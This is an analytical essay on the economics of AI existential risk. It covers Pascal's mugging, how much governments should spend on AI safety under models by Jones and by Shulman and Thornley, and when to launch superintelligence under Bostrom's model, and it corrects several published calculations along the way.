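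Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion. With any threshold, a negligible change in probability can decide whether an enormous outcome counts. The result also depends on how people group their actions. If a million donors each have a 1-in-10¹⁷ chance of preventing a catastrophe, each donor's chance falls below Monton's threshold, but their combined chance is far above it.

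### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to avoid an arbitrary threshold by using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The rule that one should choose the dominant option is hard to dispute, but on its own it settles few choices, because a gamble that may save nobody can never dominate saving one life for certain.

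Tarsney's idea is to include our uncertainty about everything else in the world. Suppose the rest of the world's value, measured in lives, is spread around a central figure and its probability density falls exponentially on both sides, by a factor of e for every s lives. A chance q of saving Y lives then dominates saving one life for certain if

q(1 − e^(−Y/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s).

With s at a billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000 people dominates saving one person for certain. A 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 10⁵² people does not dominate it, even though that gamble saves 10⁴² lives on average. In this example, a person may decline any gamble with less than about a 1-in-a-billion chance of success.

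This result depends on the tail of the background uncertainty. If that uncertainty were normally distributed, however widely, no gamble that might save nobody would dominate the certain rescue, because a normal density falls too fast in the lower tail. The cutoff also depends on the distribution's width, s. The more uncertain a person is about the universe's value, the smaller the chances of success they can be required to accept. If s were 10³⁰, they would again have to accept gambles with a 1-in-10²⁹ chance of success, provided the payoff was large enough.

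When neither option dominates, Tarsney's rule allows both. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to conclude that neither option is then better, and would use dominance only as a backup where expected values fail. That use is safer, but it doesn't change the result in the case of 10⁵² lives, because the expected value there is finite.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

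In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you trust the stranger, a large enough promised reward would give handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Critics of AI safety spending say the argument for it uses the same trick of multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability.

Defenders reply that the probabilities are not tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Decisions depend on how much a measure changes the risk, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. They point out that people are not considered fanatical for wearing a helmet on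 a 35-mile bicycle ride to reduce a 1-in-a-million risk of death.

This reply works for a government or a large foundation that accepts the estimate but, as Reflective Altruism notes, less well for a single donor. If the chance is proportional to the money, a $5,000 donation has a 1-in-20-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. The reply covers only the probability of preventing the catastrophe. An argument that relies on 10⁵² future lives also depends on the probability that such a future would follow.

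| Spending | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Chance of also securing 10⁵² lives, at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| $5,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |

Only the top left-hand figure is above Borel's threshold. All four are above Monton's, but adding one more claim with a 1% probability would bring the last below it. People who base the case on an astronomically large future are therefore open to the charge even when they speak for a whole society.

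The case for spending may not depend on such a future. At $5,000 per life, the rough cost of saving someone from malaria with bed nets, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. If the same money bought a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive, it would save 80,000 on average, so bed nets would be the better choice. Adding the 20 to 30 billion future people in the lowest estimate raises that average to between 280,000 and 380,000, which makes reducing the risk the better choice if we ignore later extinction risks. With a 1-in-30,000 chance, reducing the risk would be the better choice even counting only people now alive. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for large safety budgets without counting future generations.

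## Computing how much to spend on safety

A government that counts only people alive today may still have reason to spend heavily on AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income should go to reducing that risk.

Jones begins with a rough calculation. Valuing each life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives over two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

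But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and safety spending may remove only part of it. Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year even at the lowest expert estimates of the risk, but that figure is also for removing all of it. Jones's model allows for spending that only partly works.

### The model

A person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, humanity either goes extinct, with probability δ(x), or survives. The person chooses x to maximize

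u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for time. The risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−ax)].

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and a sets how fast the money works. To choose a, Jones asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if people spent one entire year's GDP on safety. Then a = −T ln(1 − ξ).

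The baseline assumes a 1% risk, a ten-year period and relative risk aversion of 2. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, which falls to about 122 years after ten years of ageing and discounting.

The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly a dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, that happens when

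e^(as) / (1 − s)² = a × φ × δ₀ × 122.

At the baseline, the right-hand side is 4.2, which gives s = 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving the risk lowers s to 8.3%, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. The left-hand side is always at least 1, so when the right-hand side is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending and the best budget is zero. With the other parameters at their baseline values, this happens when the risk is below about 0.24%.

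### A missing factor of ten

These budgets cost more than the safety they buy is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. According to Jones's results, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even removing the full half a percentage point would be worth only $50,000.

The error comes from mixing annual and ten-year units. The effectiveness term a includes ten years of spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption, but the equation counts the consumption people give up for only one year. Counting the cost in all ten years divides the right-hand side by ten, to 0.42 at the baseline. The best budget is then zero, and the risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. Jones's August 2025 slides allow a quick check. In them, spending a year's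 GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth $25,000 per person and costs $85,000.

The risk enters the equation only as a multiplier, so with a ten-year period each published budget is right for ten times the risk used to calculate it. A budget of 15.8% suits someone who puts the ten-year risk at 10%. Counting future people also raises the budget. Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of survival and raises the published budget to 29.5%. With costs counted in full, the same addition raises the budget from zero to 2.7%.

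Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school that Jones still puts the right amount to spend on AI safety at 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

### Averaging budgets chosen with hindsight

Because the inputs are guesses, Jones solves the model 10 million times with different values. In the published runs, the share of risk that money can remove ranges from 0 to 100%, the effect of spending a year's GDP from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Every value within a range is equally likely to be drawn.

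| Range for the risk | Mean budget, share of GDP | Runs with a budget of zero | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| 0 to 2%, adding one future generation | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

With costs counted in full, roughly five runs in six give zero in the first row, and about half do in the last.

The first range, 0 to 2%, gives no probability to the much higher estimates that Jones cites as a reason for concern. In the survey of AI researchers that the paper quotes, the median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the means were above 10%. Part of the gap may exist because Jones's risk arrives within about a decade, while some of the survey's questions cover a longer period. The survey's mean of 14.4% over a century, for instance, comes to about 1.5% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. People who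 expect superhuman AI soon would put much more of the risk in the first decade or two.

Taking the mean of the budgets is also a problem because, in each run, the person learns the true risk before choosing the best budget for it. The 8.1% is an average of budgets chosen with knowledge that nobody has. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) explain in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that climate economists have made the same mistake. The policymaker in such a simulation is never uncertain, so averaging the resulting policies tests how sensitive the model is to its inputs but does not give the best policy under uncertainty. They cite *Optimal climate policy* (Crost and Traeger, 2013) for the finding that the averaged policy can even get the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong.

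A government has to choose one budget before it knows the risk. It should maximize

u(c) + (1 − E[δ(x)]) × βV,

and because δ(x) is proportional to δ₀, only the mean of δ₀ matters. A risk spread evenly between 0 and 2% has a mean of 1%, so Jones's published equation still gives 15.8%, the same as if the risk were certainly 1%. Averaging the budgets chosen with hindsight gives 13.7% when only the risk varies. It is lower because each further increase in the risk adds less to the best budget.

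The share of the risk that money can remove and the value of a life are also multipliers, so if they vary independently of the risk, their spread doesn't change the best budget either. The spread in how quickly spending reduces the risk does change it, because that speed is inside the exponential. If spending a year's GDP might remove anything from 0 to 99% of the removable risk, the best single budget over ten years falls from 15.8% to about 12%.

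With costs counted in full, a government that is unsure only of the risk should spend nothing if it accepts a risk range of 0 to 2%, and 8.3% of GDP if it accepts a range of 0 to 10%.

### One elicited range, five budgets

An expert is unlikely to believe that every risk up to some limit is equally probable and that anything above it is impossible. Suppose instead the expert gives 0.01% and 1% as the 5th and 95th percentiles for the ten-year risk, with a midpoint of 0.1% on a logarithmic scale. The analyst then has to choose a probability distribution that fits these percentiles, calculate its mean and put that into Jones's equation.

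The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation with costs counted in full and a range ten times as high, 0.1% to 10%. Any risk above 100% counts as 100%.

| Treatment of the range | Mean risk, range 0.01% to 1% | Budget, equation as published | Mean risk, range 0.1% to 10% | Budget, costs counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 0.1% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Log-uniform | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
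| Lognormal | 0.27% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Log-Laplace, exponent 1 | 0.42% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Uniform | 0.5% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 8.4% |

Given an expert's two answers, an analyst who uses the midpoint recommends spending nothing. With the published equation, an analyst who fits a lognormal to the same answers recommends about $400 billion a year for the United States, and one who fits a log-Laplace recommends about $2 trillion. About two thirds of the log-Laplace's mean comes from the 5% chance that the risk is above 1%.

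The curves give such different budgets because their means lie just above the point at which spending becomes worthwhile. On the right-hand side of the table, the log-Laplace's mean is about a fifth higher than the log-uniform's, but its budget is four times as large. If the expert's range is 0.01% to 1% and the analyst counts costs in full, every mean in the second column is far below the 2.4% threshold. All five treatments then give a budget of zero, so the choice of tail doesn't affect the decision.

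In the higher range, the uniform leads to the most spending because it puts half its probability above 5%, even though it has none beyond about 10.6%. The beta fitted earlier to the same range implies a budget of 3.4% of GDP, also more than the log-Laplace, which has the heaviest tail. If the expert also gives a median of 1%, the analyst can discard the uniform and the beta, and the remaining budgets run from 0.7% to 2.9% of GDP.

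The log-Laplace also loses some of its lead in the higher range, from 6.4% to 2.9% of GDP, because the 100% limit is only ten times the top of that range, compared with a hundred times the top of the lower one.

Choosing the wrong budget can be a small mistake even when the budgets differ greatly. If the log-Laplace distribution is right and the government spends nothing, it misses a net gain of about 0.4% of GDP a year, because a budget near the threshold produces benefits worth only slightly more than it costs. If the uniform distribution is right, spending nothing misses a gain of about 4.5% of GDP a year.

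### Pricing a fixed package

An analyst can ask whether a particular package of measures is worth its price, rather than look for the best budget. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* does this for the United States. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combines published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade.

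Their package costs less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that it would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
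- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test under the least favorable official assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The paper describes a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points as more realistic. The benefits would then be more than five times the costs, or more than twenty times with the government's main value of life and a 3% discount rate.

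Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They argue that anyone who treats the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad must accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could keep such a policy. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. If a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and then a 10% chance of ending civilization, halving either probability removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

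The calculation depends on a probability distribution for the risk, even though it doesn't use one. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the 1.85% starting risk. If the true risk is a tenth as large and the package still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit is $65 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test. The size of the risk would be irrelevant only if the package removed 0.1 points however large the risk was.

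Most of the package's money also goes to pandemic prevention, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same method, that $10 billion is worth spending if it has at least a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe in the next decade. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a 1-in-100,000 chance for $1 billion. If the chance grows in proportion to the money, $10 billion would have a 1-in-10,000 chance, about six times the minimum.

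### Doubts about the inputs

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions most of its parts, starting with the survey. Besides being affected by wording, answers may depend on how easily people can picture a disaster. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect its organizers' concern about extinction. If these effects inflated the mean from a true value of 1% to 10%, the best budget would rise from zero to 15.8%, with costs counted in full.

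Some people won't commit to a single distribution for the risk. Lashkari suggests modelling them as ambiguity-averse, meaning that they judge each budget by the highest risk they consider possible. Their decision then depends on the far end of the tail instead of the mean, even if they adopted this rule because the tail is unknown. With costs counted in full, someone who considers risks up to 2% would spend nothing, someone who considers risks up to 10% would spend 15.8% of GDP, and someone who can't rule out certain extinction would spend about 40%.

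Lashkari also objects that the government in Jones's model chooses only once, while a real government would learn about the danger as AI develops. Lemoine and Rudik recommend replacing the single choice with a rule that sets each year's policy according to what has happened so far. For AI, such a rule would strengthen Bates's case for early research into how dangerous the systems are.

The price of a life is also open to dispute. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, compares it with what the United States pays to protect itself from asteroids. Chevalier roughly estimates that about $3 billion of spending halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that saves around 4,000 American lives on average, at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones uses. At that price, and with costs counted in full, Jones's baseline would justify spending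 only if the AI risk exceeded 24%.

Asteroid budgets are weak evidence of what people think survival is worth. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority, and only 9% opposed it. Spending may be low because voters struggle to judge tiny probabilities, or because each country is tempted to rely on others. A country that acts alone to prevent extinction pays the full cost but receives only its own share of the benefit. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, at least on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

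### How well the money works

All these budgets depend on what safety spending achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that there is no estimate of how much a month of safety research lowers the danger. Jones assumes a figure, and Shulman and Thornley use their own judgment to choose one.

The next table varies only the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. It keeps the elicited range of 0.1% to 10% and counts costs in full.

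| Share eliminated by a year's GDP | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 8.8% |

The choice of curve changes the budget by a large factor only in the middle row. Under every curve, no spending is justified if safety spending is ineffective, and at least 5% of GDP is justified if it is highly effective.

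The estimates of effectiveness also vary more than the tails do. If money could remove the whole risk and a year's GDP would eliminate 99% of it, spending is worthwhile above a risk of 0.18%. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk and a year's GDP would eliminate a fifth of that, the threshold is 18%. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, while the means of the four curves differ by a factor of two. For this range, a better estimate of how much risk safety work removes would be more useful than a better estimate of the tail.

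The effect of the first few billion dollars is especially uncertain. Under Jones's baseline, reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 costs about $90 billion, while Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could be enough. The exponential risk function contributes to this gap because it makes the first dollar hardly more effective than the billionth. But the first few safety research projects might be cheap and very productive.

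Jones also gives a simpler formula that allows for this:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the budget is 1.8% of GDP. Counting the cost over ten years reduces it to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. Actual worldwide spending was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a 2025 reprint from the New York Times.

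If the elasticity stays at 0.01 as spending rises, increasing the annual budget from $100 million to $56 billion lowers the risk by about 6%, from 1% to 0.94%. That reduction is worth around $2 trillion to Americans and costs $560 billion over the decade. So at the same 1% risk, one plausible risk function supports multiplying the present budget by more than 500, while Jones's exponential function supports no spending. Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01, and no data exist that could replace it.

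Spending might also do harm, which Jones's simulations exclude because in them the effect of spending a year's GDP on safety is never below zero. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off, since many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.05 percentage points, a fifth of what it would be if the program were certain to lower the risk.

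Some decisions about safety research depend less than others on the size of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its paying customers or from its work on stronger models. In a simulation based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the company moves some of its customers' computing power to safety, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. In both cases, the same condition determines which source the computing power should come from. Forecasters with low and high estimates of the risk could therefore agree on the source while disagreeing about how much extra safety research to do.

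The effectiveness of safety research matters much more when a regulator promises to keep the risk below a fixed level. Gan's other paper considers a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe combined with a twelve-month limit on any delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no division of the company's computing power can meet both limits.

Jones's model also assumes that a government can buy safety without changing how fast AI develops. Lashkari doubts this, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further, arguing in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If he is right, the main sacrifice made for safety is the loss or delay of the benefits of faster progress, which a research budget leaves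 out.

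## Deciding whether to build or delay

The benefits people lose by slowing AI down have a tail too. A forecaster who can't rule out that AI kills everyone usually can't rule out that it makes people a thousand times richer or lets them live for centuries, so a fat tail doesn't favor caution by itself. The decision depends on how much an extreme gain is worth to the people who receive it.

### The risk people would accept for higher living standards

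In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. A one-step version shows what drives the answer. Suppose AI kills everyone with probability p, and otherwise multiplies consumption by m, immediately and permanently. Death has a utility of zero. Today's utility is 6, on a scale that makes a year of life worth six years' consumption, the American ratio Jones uses. If all goes well, utility becomes

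- 6 + ln m, if relative risk aversion is 1 (log utility)
- 7 − 1/m, if it is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2m²), if it is 3.

The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(m) is more than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(m).

| AI multiplies consumption by | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
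| 1 million | 70% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With log utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 units of utility, so the acceptable risk keeps rising as consumption grows. With a risk aversion of 2, utility can never exceed 7. People who already have 6 units can gain at most one more, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above 14.3%.

Whether the upper tail of growth matters depends on risk aversion. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 95% chance of multiplying consumption by 10 and a 5% chance of multiplying it by at least 100. One analyst assumes exactly 100 in those cases, and another assumes a trillion. With log utility, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 29% for the first analyst and 37% for the second, so at a risk of 33% the first would delay and the second would build. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk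 is 13.1% for both.

Even log utility keeps expected utility finite when m follows a power law. If m follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has an exponent of 0.5, the average gain in consumption is infinite, but the average of ln m is 2. The acceptable risk is then 25% with log utility and 10% with a risk aversion of 2.

The ceiling is also an assumption about extremes. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, cites Philip Trammell's point that unlimited wealth buys a better life now than it did 1,000 years ago, because people have since invented medicines and electronics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, unlimited wealth would justify a 57% risk, even with a risk aversion of 2.

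Large gains may also come with large risks, as Jones suspects. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI doubles consumption at a 1% risk of extinction, and in the other it multiplies consumption by 100 at a 50% risk. With log utility, multiplying the average chance of survival by the average utility of success gives 6.44, above today's utility of 6. But calculating expected utility in each world and then averaging gives 5.96, slightly below today's level. An analyst who adds a fat tail to the benefits should therefore ask how dangerous AI would be in the worlds where it produces those benefits.

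### Growth over time

Jones's first model spreads the gamble over many years. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, each year of use brings a 1% risk of extinction, and people choose when to switch it off. Another year of use adds growth g and costs a probability δ of losing everything, so they should stop when

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With log utility, it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.

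If the risk is 2% a year instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. The threshold is a yearly risk of 1.67%. So with log utility, a small change in the estimated risk can shift the result from a 55-fold rise in living standards to a complete ban.

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption. That person would start using the AI at any risk below 4% a year.

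In this model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. Houlden adds 2% growth without the AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, these changes shorten the best period of use from 37 years to 15.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research before people start using an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. It is worthwhile only if utility is close to logarithmic and either people discount the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

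More risk-averse people gain less from a pause because they would use the AI for less time. Under Jones's stopping rule, people with a risk aversion of 2 would run it for about 5 years, while people with log utility would run it for 80, so the more risk-averse group would benefit much less from a slightly lower yearly risk. Houlden's estimates of the best pause length contained a coding error, and corrected code released in August 2025 finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

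### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's other model compares using AI permanently with never using it. The extinction risk comes all at once, and consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. The table shows the highest acceptable risk, with and without medical advances that raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
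|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is half of the earlier ceiling of 14.3%, because ordinary growth would eventually bring part of the same gain.

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, doubling the length of life matters far more than raising growth from 10% to infinity, because extra consumption loses value as people get richer while an extra year of life does not. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", so longer lives can directly offset a higher risk of extinction.

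If the value of a life grows in proportion to its length, the upper tail matters again. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

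Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that superintelligence would give people 60 years of life and a 10% chance that it would give them 1,400. The average is 194 years, and the acceptable risk is 79%, more than double what it would be without the 10% chance of very long lives.

Discounting limits this effect, just as risk aversion limits the value of consumption. With a discount rate of 3% a year, even eternal life is worth only 33 years of life today, so the acceptable risk can't exceed 45%. In the same example, the small chance of 1,400 years raises the acceptable risk only from 15% to 19%.

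Jones finds a similar sensitivity when people barely discount the future. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, reducing the discounting this far lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same, because the future people could lose counts for more. If AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate in that case is 0.05% a year, so half of the value lies more than 1,300 years ahead. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently speeds up population growth. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

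### When to launch

Few people think the choice is now or never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. In his model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year of delay, but some people die before they can benefit. The table shows the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
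|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The published table gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand entry. A reader found the mistake, and the paper's own formula gives 31.

Bostrom's formula amounts to a simple rule. If h is the share of today's population that dies each year and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, people should wait as long as the risk is above

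(h − 1/1,400) / (h + r).

With a 10% yearly reduction, r is 0.105. Bostrom sets h at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life if the yearly chance of death is constant. These values give a threshold of 19%. For a fixed launch date, only the mean of an uncertain initial risk matters, so every curve fitted to the earlier range of 0.1% to 10% leads to an immediate launch.

However, an annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high for the near future. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate, the threshold falls to 6%, and the best delay for an initial risk of 20% rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That delay would be somewhat shorter if the model also accounted for today's population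 aging.

The delay is even longer if the goal is humanity's survival rather than the life expectancy of people now alive. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the background risk of extinction from other causes. The threshold becomes h/(h + r), where h is now the background risk. The next table applies both rules to an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

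| Goal | Yearly loss from waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Life expectancy, actual death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% background risk | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent, and warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. The table shows how large that difference can be.

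Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers may learn fastest once they can study a finished system, before anyone uses it widely. In one scenario, he assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for about the first four months, at 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. This strategy of building quickly and then pausing before wide use, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", rests on assumed rates of safety progress.

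### Objections to counting only people now alive

The strongest replies to Bostrom concern what his calculation leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the paper counts years of life and their quality but not what people want. Many people want their children to live well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a more complex moral view and that its results are not a final recommendation.

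Another reader tested how much a modest concern for future generations would matter. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. This test keeps the paper's high death rate, so it probably exaggerates what people would have to give up.

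A defender of the paper doubts that most people care so much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, most political debate concerns the living, and a survey found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. These are good reasons not to assume that voters give future generations the same weight as the living. But the recalculation assumes only that people would make a small sacrifice, and they would still expect to live for a thousand years.

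The same discussion shows why life expectancy is a poor measure of extinction. According to a footnote in the paper, its risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people would therefore pass the same test as a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, and anyone who cares about humanity's survival should consider the second worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable.

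In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the risk of launching, even if launching would benefit most people on average. Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out this need for consent, because a patient can refuse a risky operation but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

### The value of keeping the choice open

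A government that waits can still build AI later, but it can't undo a decision that causes extinction. Comparing building now with never building ignores this difference. As Jones notes, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2023 that it can be best to delay a technology with large harms and large benefits if some of the harms are irreversible. Houlden adds that a pause may be valuable because people can learn how dangerous AI is before they commit to building it.

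Suppose AI would multiply consumption by 10 and people have a risk aversion of 2, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 13%. An analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The mean risk is 6.9%, which is below 13%, so building now is better than never building. The table compares these two choices with waiting five years, using a discount rate of 3%.

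| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Never build | 6.00 |
| Build now | 6.42 |
| Wait five years for a test that is right 80% of the time | 6.46 |
| Wait five years and learn the true risk | 6.64 |

Waiting is better because people can avoid building AI if it would be very dangerous. It would be worth waiting up to 19 years if they were sure to learn the true risk, and almost 8 years with the 80% accurate test.

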